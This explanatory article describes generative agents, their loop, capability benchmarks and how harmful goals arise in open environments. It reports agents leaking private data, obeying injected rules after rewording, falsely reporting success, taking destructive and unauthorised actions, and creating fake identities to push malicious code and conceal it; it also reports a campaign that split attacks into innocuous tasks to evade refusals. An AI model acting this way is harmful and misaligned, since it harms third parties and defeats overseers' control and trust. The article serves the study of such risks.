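# Generative agents and how to recognise those with harmful goals in open environments

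## What a generative agent is and how it differs from a chatbot

A generative agent is a software system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, planning its next step and acting through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. A chatbot often runs on the same model, but it only answers messages, so the person reading the answers has to take any action. Companies use agents to write software and handle customer queries, and individuals use them as assistants to buy things, make bookings and handle correspondence.

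Many agents now work on the public web, among people, services and other agents that have no particular reason to trust them. Some pursue harmful goals because somebody gave them a harmful task, an outsider hijacked them, or they developed a goal in training that nobody gave them. Anyone dealing with an agent has to judge whether its goals are harmful, usually after seeing only a small part of its behaviour.

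### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces text and cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. Some of its text, however, is a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to run it with. The harness is ordinary software that reads the call, runs the function and returns the result to the model as new input. The scaffold is additional software that supplies particular tools, memory and services. "Harness" is sometimes used loosely to cover both.

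One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a context, which holds the task and the history of earlier tool calls with their results.
2. The model reads the context and produces either one or more tool calls or a final answer.
3. If the harness has an approval checkpoint for that kind of call, it stops and asks a person. Otherwise it runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

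The run ends when the model produces a final answer. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agents' computing costs, both describe the process in essentially this way. The second paper adds that the harness can run several independent tool calls at once.

The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so what looks like memory is text that the harness supplies again each time. This becomes a problem on long tasks because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that its harness needs strategies for keeping the context manageable. Other agents write notes to a file or database and fetch them later with a tool. In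 every case, the operator's instructions, the agent's own notes and whatever strangers wrote on the pages it visited all reach the model as text in one context, so an outsider can redirect the agent without changing its software.

Words such as "plan" and "decide" are shorthand here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if they came from a person. They make no claim about understanding or intent.

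*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed mixing reasoning and action in one stream of text. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, with models either reasoning in text without looking anything up, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, or issuing actions without reasoning about them. At step $t$, an agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of past observations and actions, and it picks its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An action from $\mathcal{L}$, called a "thought", is added to the context for later steps to use, but it doesn't affect the environment or produce an observation.

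ReAct's first results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct, 25.7% when it only acted, and 29.4% when it only reasoned. The best score, 35.1%, came from running ReAct and switching to pure reasoning when ReAct failed to finish. ReAct's clearer advantage was that it invented less. Yao and colleagues labelled a sample of runs by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. ReAct more often failed through bad reasoning, such as repeating the same thought and action. On a text-based household game and a simulated shop, it beat trained systems by 34 and 10 percentage points with only one or two worked examples in the prompt.

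Researchers disagree about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which the interleaving made no real difference. Performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms hurt it. This is a serious objection to the 2022 explanation but a weaker one to the loop, because developers no longer rely on a few examples in a prompt. Reid and colleagues note that developers now train models directly, by reinforcement learning, to make multi-step plans and use tools. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* still treats ReAct as the representative agent workflow.

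### One request, two systems

Suppose a woman who pays too much for her phone plan asks both a chatbot and an agent to find a cheaper plan and switch her to it.

The chatbot reads her message and may ask how much data she uses. It then lists some providers, advises her on keeping her number, and perhaps gives a few prices from its training data, which may be out of date. Nothing outside the conversation has changed. She still has to open the providers' sites, compare the prices, fill in a form and cancel the old contract, and at each step she can notice if the advice was bad.

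The agent has access to her mailbox, a browser and a payment card.

| Step | What the agent reads | What the model decides | What changes in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her request and her last three bills | She pays for 30 GB a month and uses about 6 | Nothing |
| 2 | A comparison site and four providers' price pages | Two plans fit, and one has no minimum term | Nothing, beyond entries in the sites' logs |
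| 3 | Her current contract | She can leave without a fee | Nothing |
| 4 | Her reply to an approval request | She agrees, so it can go ahead | She has authorised a purchase |
| 5 | The new provider's sign-up form | Which of her details go in which field | The provider holds her address and card number, and a contract exists |
| 6 | The old provider's chat window, where an automated assistant offers a discount | The discount is too small, so it asks for the code that releases her number | The old provider issues the code |
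| 7 | A confirmation email | The task is complete | Her number moves and the old contract ends |

The chatbot and the agent in this story could use the same model and differ only in their harness and tools. Through step 3, a chatbot with a search function and a few pasted bills could do most of what the agent has done. From step 5 on, the agent commits her money and personal details, and she would have to argue with a company to reverse it. If the agent misread the bills in step 1, the outcome can be wrong even if each later step is sensible.

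The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) similarly states that purely conversational systems fail at much digital work because they cannot carry out actions or check the outcome. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents for smaller companies, places the "copilot" between chatbots and agents. A copilot assists a person who is already working on a task.

### Smallville and the first use of the name

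The term "generative agent" originally had a narrower meaning. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used it for software characters that simulate believable human behaviour. They built a small game town called Smallville with 25 of these characters. Each ran on a version of ChatGPT and started from one paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances.

A language model given only a character's background and the time of day will produce a plausible action for that moment, but its actions over a whole day will not make sense together. For example, a student named Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. Park and colleagues added three mechanisms to prevent this.

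The first is the memory stream, a dated list in plain English of everything the character has perceived. The whole list would not fit in the model's context, so the system scores each memory against the present situation and passes on the top of the ranking:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The system scales recency, importance and relevance to values between 0 and 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory forms. For example, it rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation.

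Reflection uses these records and starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The model receives the latest 100 memories, proposes three questions about them, and draws conclusions, citing particular memories as evidence. The conclusions go back into the stream. To plan, the model sketches the day in five to eight blocks, breaks those into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, and revises the plan when something unexpected happens.

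To test the design, 100 people ranked interview answers from different versions of the same character. On a rating scale borrowed from competitive gaming, the full system scored 29.89. The score fell to 26.88 without reflection and 25.64 without reflection or planning. With no access to memory, it was 21.21, slightly below the 22.95 scored by paid workers who answered in character. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the workers set a low standard, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the comparison with the workers.

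A second experiment is more relevant to recognising goals. The researchers added one line to the memory of a character, Isabella, giving her the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days, twelve other characters, about half the town, heard about the party, and five came to the right café at the right time. An observer watching only those five guests would have had trouble working out whose idea the party was, or that anybody had planted it.

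"Generative agent" in the broader sense means any system in which a generative model repeatedly observes, plans and acts through tools towards a goal. It need not simulate a person. Most people now call such systems AI agents. The programmer Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that "agent" has many definitions and that most people who use the word assume everyone shares theirs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science, including Park's, and look for what they have in common.

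### Degrees of agency

They arrive at four properties, and give each a scale from 0 to 5.

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction. It runs from a system that can only do what its principal dictates to one that performs all its tasks with no oversight.
- **Efficacy** is the power to perceive and change an environment. The score combines how much the system can change with where it acts: in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or on physical things directly.
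- **Goal complexity** rises from one aim pursued directly, through goals that the system breaks into subgoals and has to balance, to goals that it generates for itself.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks, from a single game up to everything people do with their minds.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored ChatGPT-3.5 at 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it had tools. Both models are old now, but the comparison shows what tools add. Autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise by one point, while generality stays the same. The scales are also useful when people disagree about what "agent" means.

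A thermostat senses a room and acts on it without anyone's help, so it meets the oldest of the seven definitions of an agent. That definition, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors. The thermostat scores 1 for goal complexity and generality because it has one goal and one task, and it isn't a generative agent because it has no generative model. Oddly, it scores 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude with its tools, because the scale gives higher scores for acting on physical things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy scores as rough guides, and the thermostat's score shows this roughness. So does the difficulty of classifying a web agent's most ordinary kind of task, such as signing up for a phone plan through a web form. This is neither a simulation nor a physical act, and no human intermediary carries it out,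 so it has no obvious place among the three environments.

A chatbot that makes one tool call is a borderline case, where what the tool can change matters more than the number of calls. If the tool is a web search and the harness stops after one result, the system completes the loop at most once and cannot change its approach based on what it found. Its efficacy remains that of a chatbot because a person still has to act on the answer. If the one call is to a payment service instead, the system has greater efficacy, even though the loop is no longer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

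A fixed workflow is not a generative agent. For example, a refund system might send each complaint to a model for classification, send the category to a second prompt that drafts a reply, and then pay out by a rule. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a workflow because code written in advance sets the path, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and advises developers to start with workflows, which are cheaper and easier to test. Reid and colleagues are stricter and do not count any system without the loop as an agent. The refund system can still do real damage, but its order of steps and most of its purpose are set in code that somebody wrote, so anyone who wants to know what it is for can read the code or ask the author. An agent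 works out much of its path only during the run.

A coding agent that asks permission before every command is still an agent, because it chooses its own next step, reads the result and adapts. The approvals lower its autonomy to about 2, where the principal has to stay engaged, but they don't change its goal complexity or generality. They also protect less than they appear to. Reid and colleagues describe "consent fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests start to approve them without looking. An operator can also switch the approvals off in the harness, which raises the system's autonomy without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore treat an agent's profile as something that changes with the deployment.

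All four scales measure how much a system can do. Goal complexity is the most relevant to harm, but it measures only how intricate a goal is. An agent that switches phone plans for customers and an agent that steals phone numbers could therefore score the same on all four.

### The parties to an agent's work

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task, and its user is the person who gives it requests. If the woman with the expensive phone plan runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on her own laptop, she is both. If she uses a price-comparison company's switching agent, the company is the operator and she is the user.

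A principal is anyone who authorises an agent to act on their behalf. The comparison company's agent has two principals, the company and the user, and their interests can conflict. The company may earn a commission from one provider, while the user wants the lowest bill. If the agent steers her to that provider when another would be cheaper, it serves its operator at her expense. Whether that counts as a harmful goal depends on which principal's wishes it is judged against, so anyone who calls an agent disloyal needs to specify which principal it is disloyal to.

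The counterparty is the person, service or agent on the other side of an interaction. The woman's agent has two counterparties: the new provider and the old provider's automated assistant, whose operator has an interest in keeping the customer. The woman's agent is in turn the assistant's counterparty. Neither the agent nor the assistant can easily tell whom the other acts for, although several groups have proposed identifiers that would let an agent show this.

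### Open environments

How much that ignorance matters depends on where the two agents meet. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. The insurer sets the permissions and can inspect or turn off any agent. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

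Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. No participant can look inside another's agents, but the rules bind everyone, and somebody mediates. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer whose agent is authorised to spend up to $20,000. Midway through a negotiation that lasts several days, the buyer corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot simply undo the purchase, but the marketplace has a dispute process.

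An open environment has no such process, because an agent and its counterparties share no governing authority or agreed rules. The public web is the main example. Reid and colleagues describe trust in such environments as "verified or absent". An agent cannot assume that its counterparty is honest, is run by a known organisation, or is even an AI system. Some participants may voluntarily adopt common standards, such as shared registries of agents. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance and judge today's versions largely immature.

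The law still applies in open environments. Fraud is illegal there too, and a contract that an agent signs may well bind somebody. But legal enforcement is slow compared with the speed at which agents act, and it needs a person or company to pursue. An agent on the web may not give a name or address.

Whether an agent works in an open environment depends on how it is deployed, not how strong it is. A company puts its agents in one by deciding to let them deal with strangers, and a consumer can do the same without a risk department to approve it first. An agent can also stray into one during a run by following a counterparty's link out of a marketplace and onto the web. The phone-plan agent works in the open from step 2, when it loads its first comparison page.

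### What an observer has to judge

At step 5, the new phone provider receives a form with a name, an address, a card number and a request to transfer an existing phone number. It does not see the woman's request to the agent, the bills, the prices the agent compared or her approval. A thief who wanted the text-message codes that protect her bank account could have an agent open an account in her name and move her number to a phone he controls, and the provider would receive much the same form.

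The operator is far better placed, although in the second case the operator is the thief. An operator can keep the trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including its observations, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning.

A goal here means an outcome that an agent's conduct tends towards across varied situations, whether or not the agent states it. A single form shows the provider the agent's conduct in only one situation. Reid and colleagues warn that evidence of trustworthiness builds up only over repeated interactions and that a hostile counterparty can easily manipulate it. They advise organisations to assume that any counterparty in an open environment may be an adversary. That is a sensible rule for designing one's own agents, but it doesn't help the provider decide what to do with the form, because a provider that turned away every agent it could not verify would turn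 away the woman's agent as well as the thief's. The provider has to judge an agent's goal from the part of its conduct it has seen.

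## What agents can do online and how the same abilities cause harm

The woman's agent and the thief's agent both have to read a website, fill in a form and get a code, so we can infer little about an agent's goal from its ability to do these things. Measuring ability is still useful because it shows how much damage a harmful agent could do and how often a harmless one will go wrong.

### Operating software and writing code

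An agent that can use a browser and ordinary desktop programs can file an expense claim, compare prices or move a phone number. It can also open accounts in stolen names. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) for work in browsers and desktop programs. It has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Most involve carrying information between at least two applications or services, while only a minority did in the first OSWorld.

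The first version marked every task as a pass or a fail, while the new one also gives credit for partial progress. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring unfamiliar software, defines the two totals for $N$ tasks with scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

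An agent that scores 1, 0.9 and 0.8 on three tasks gets a Partial score of 90 and a Binary score of 33. Binary is the relevant score for the woman with the phone plan, since a switch that is nine-tenths complete may leave her without a working phone. Partial progress may be enough for a fraudster, because an agent that collects card details and then fails at the checkout still has them. Totals also depend on which tasks are included. *RSIAgent* uses an offline subset of 82 tasks, so its results are not comparable with those on all 108.

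Agents' ability to write and run code has been measured for longer than their other abilities. Companies use coding agents to fix bugs and build software, and the same skill lets an agent find and exploit flaws in other people's systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

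Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, which suits agents unusually well. Reid and colleagues explain that a program can check the output and errors show up quickly, which gives developers a good signal for training agents. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the result, so a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is not evidence that an agent can do two days of a solicitor's work.

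Testers often measure how well an agent can attack computer systems with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models this way, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on these exercises and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 could discover weaknesses and produce pieces of an attack but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself, which kept the model below "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's risk framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level.

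### Accounts and memory

An agent needs a mailbox, a login or a payment method for most useful errands, and anyone who hijacks the agent gains some use of them. OpenAI tested this on Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker got Vendy to cancel somebody else's order, cut its prices and sell a product worth over $100 for 50 cents. By OpenAI's own figures, one hijacking technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a success rate of a few per cent is useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

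Memory across sessions lets an agent remember next year that its user dislikes long contracts. It also lets a bad instruction outlast the conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent called Ash. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to remember a set of rules that the researcher could keep editing. When the researcher later told Ash to follow the rules, it refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied every time. Among other things, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from a chat server.

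### Persuasion

A persuasive agent can negotiate a discount or raise money for charity, and it can also run a scam. Researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities have compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude and ChatGPT, raised agreement by about 13 percentage points more than the control chat did.

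| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

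The humans had good reasons to try hard, since the debaters chose the topics and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Even then, the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a fraudster has no reason to limit it in this way.

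These conversations were about the merits of real policies, so the result doesn't directly show how well an AI system can get a stranger to believe a false identity. The last experiment tested something closer to what a fraudster wants people to do, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. All of these systems only exchanged messages, whereas an agent could also find the people, contact them and handle the payment.

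### Reliability and repetition

Reid and colleagues distinguish being able to do a task under given conditions from doing it consistently across repeated trials. The difference grows with the length of the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, the result over 100 steps is

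$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

So an agent that almost never makes a mistake would fail nearly two out of three long tasks. To succeed on 80% of them, it would need to get about 99.8% of steps right.

The calculation treats every error as final, which is too pessimistic for an agent. An agent sees the result of each action, so it can notice a failed step and try again. Suppose that it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps. The chance of getting past a step, with or without a repair, becomes

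$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r.$$

If the agent repairs half of its failures, $p'$ is 0.995 and it completes 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, $p'$ is 0.999 and it completes 90%. Better error-checking can therefore make an unreliable agent useful even if it makes just as many initial mistakes.

An agent can't correct every error. It can repeat a mistyped search, but it can't take back a payment to a stranger. It also has to notice the error, and Shapira and colleagues found several agents that reported success when the files or emails showed otherwise. Errors also aren't really independent. Reid and colleagues point out that in long plans, an early mistake compounds over every later step.

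An agent that often fails can still be useful to a fraudster, because agents work quickly and an operator can run many copies at once. A shopper can use the same abilities to check a hundred shops in parallel, but she needs her particular purchase to go through, while a fraudster doesn't mind which victim pays. If a fraudster's agent succeeds in only 10% of attempts and makes 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that catches one message will probably catch others like it, but unreliability still protects the public much less than the failure rate of a single run would suggest.

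### Agents of Chaos

Benchmarks give an agent one task, usually with no other people or agents involved. Shapira and colleagues wanted to see what happens when agents with working tools deal with many people, some of them hostile. They set up six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own isolated virtual machine. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6, while Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights. The agents had owners, email accounts, memory files and access to a Discord chat server. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

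For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The researchers deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels.

Several agents gave away private information. After a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash sent him 124 email records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine emails. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in an email, but sent the whole email when asked for it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

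Others did damage far out of proportion to the request. A researcher gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email setup, then reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner lost the agent's mail connection, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In another case, Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and kept rejecting the remedies Ash offered. Ash eventually erased its records of the researchers and agreed to leave the server, but stayed when its owner told it to.

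When a researcher posed as Ash's owner in a channel the researcher had already used, the attempt failed because Ash noticed that the account was the same as before. In a new private channel without that history, Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks ended, a researcher again posed as the owner and got Ash to email an invented accusation to its whole mailing list.

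The researchers also got Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. Shapira and colleagues first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days, but they later wrote that the agents stopped by themselves after about an hour.

In five further cases, attempts to cause harm failed. One agent refused to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, even when the researcher disguised them or claimed special authority. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis, which had given out bank details, would not alter the stored emails that contained them. Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and Mira. It warned Mira, which announced that it would stop complying. The researchers could not find this new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

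In the last of these cases, Doug and Mira rejected an email from a man who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They were right to reject it, but they checked by asking that same Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email had been true.

The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often. The researchers were looking for failures, did not record every unsuccessful attempt and started most of the agents' actions themselves. The study is more informative about how an agent's actions can mislead observers about its goals. No owner had set a harmful task, but a stranger who saw only the 124 email records leave the mailbox could reasonably have taken Ash for a data thief. An outside agent did make a similar mistake. The woman who had shared the password had asked for its deletion,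 but after Ash described the deleted secret on Moltbook, a social network for agents, the outside agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

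AISI had made the conditions deliberately permissive. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with attacks. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but they did not explain how the agents could use the internet and did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope.

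In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes to the code, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. When someone publicly objected to the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

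AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The monitoring that detected the traffic covered AISI's systems in general and had not been built to watch the test.

Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how the models behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later runs built on what earlier ones had left online. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task and thinks the faulty prompts contributed. The prompts can't be the whole cause, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI does not know how much the agents' behaviour depended on treating the people they contacted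 as part of a fictional exercise.

In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responds that the incident shows the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely. The company is also conducting its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) reports that in the incident its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services and made a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet, though the server did not work as intended. OpenAI stresses that the configuration did not reflect ordinary use, and promises to review how it agrees scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers.

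The configuration OpenAI described is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from the public versions of these models. It is less reassuring about agents in general, since agents on the web normally have internet access and the operator of an open-weight model need not install any filters. OpenAI also found, in tests on coding tasks rather than hacking exercises, that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, although the absolute rates were low.

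The maintainer saw the agent behave as a criminal's agent might, but its task was a legitimate exercise. The maintainer could reject the code without deciding whether the agent was a criminal's. To judge whether the agent's goal was harmful, someone would have had to decide whether deception for a permitted task counts as a harmful goal.

### Harm outside the laboratory

AISI has found no evidence that the 19 actions harmed anyone, though some had a limited effect in the real world. Other tests have affected outsiders. In one that OpenAI describes, run by the security-testing company Irregular, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site and operated it using credentials it found.

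Anthropic (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the first three incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

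All of these break-ins were real, and the people running the tests had not intended them. Operators have also used agents to cause harm deliberately, as in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

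## Stating which harmful goals are being looked for

The agents in GTG-1002 did what their operators wanted, so checking whether they obeyed would have found nothing wrong. Whether a goal is harmful is a separate question from whether it diverges from the operator's. A divergent goal is one the agent pursues although its operator did not set it and would not endorse it.

| | The operator set or would endorse the goal | The goal diverges from the operator's |
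|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A thief's agent moves a woman's phone number to his phone | A company's agent blackmails a manager who plans to replace it |
| **Not harmful** | The woman's own agent switches her to a cheaper plan | The thief's agent refuses to move the number |

A phone provider needs to know whether an agent's goal is harmful. If the agent is about to steal a customer's number, it makes no difference to the customer whether a thief asked for this or the agent came up with it. An operator is more concerned with whether the agent is still doing the job it was given. Tests of obedience therefore protect operators better than they protect everyone else.

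An agent can change cells during a single run. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his startup. The accounts showed a $35,000 payment to Marcus. At his request, the agent relabelled it as a general reserve, which the researchers call harmful compliance. The agent refused when he then asked it to rewrite the board minutes to make the payment look approved.

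In another run, the agent leaked the records to the company's lawyer and, after Marcus told it to stop, warned the investors as well. This was plainly divergent, but it is harder to say whether it was harmful, because the investors benefited. Lynch and colleagues still count it as a failure because the agent took an irreversible step with private information and could have been wrong about Marcus. Observers have to agree on whose losses count before looking for harmful goals, or they will classify the same conduct differently.

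The researchers ran the fraud scenario 20 times per model. DeepSeek V4 falsified records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These results show that the behaviour recurs, but they don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers had searched for failures and tuned the scenario against particular models.

### Malicious operators and hijacked agents

Harm can come from a malicious operator, an outsider who hijacks the agent, a goal acquired in training, a goal acquired during operation or through memory, overreach in pursuit of the assigned task, or plain error. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides harm more coarsely into misuse, malfunction and misalignment, and counts both harmful requests and harmful fine-tuning as misuse. The finer division is more useful for choosing a remedy, because banning a user stops their requests but doesn't repair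 a model that has been fine-tuned to cause harm.

GTG-1002 is the best-documented case of a malicious operator. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

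Claude would probably have refused an open request to spy on a government agency. The operators instead said they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and their framework divided the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate by itself, such as scanning a network or checking a password.

The evidence of a malicious operator is therefore in the instructions and in the way the tasks fit together. The operator has all this evidence but no reason to share it. A victim sees only the intrusion into its own network. Anthropic could look across sessions and accounts, and it eventually detected the campaign from the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

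These remedies target the operator, which makes sense because he could carry on with a different model. They depend on a provider that can see the sessions, and an operator who runs an open-weight model on his own machines has no such provider. GTG-1002 was not the only case of misuse. Malpedia, a library of malware and the groups behind it, lists 37 groups under a September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic, although that count doesn't show how many of them used agents.

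A hijacked agent can behave exactly like one deployed by a thief, and the party it deals with may see no difference. The operator can tell them apart if the record of the agent's trajectory is intact. If the agent was hijacked, the record should contain text from an outsider, perhaps on a web page or in an email, and the agent's behaviour should change after it reads that text. The operator can also run the agent again without the text. If its behaviour returns to normal, the text was probably responsible.

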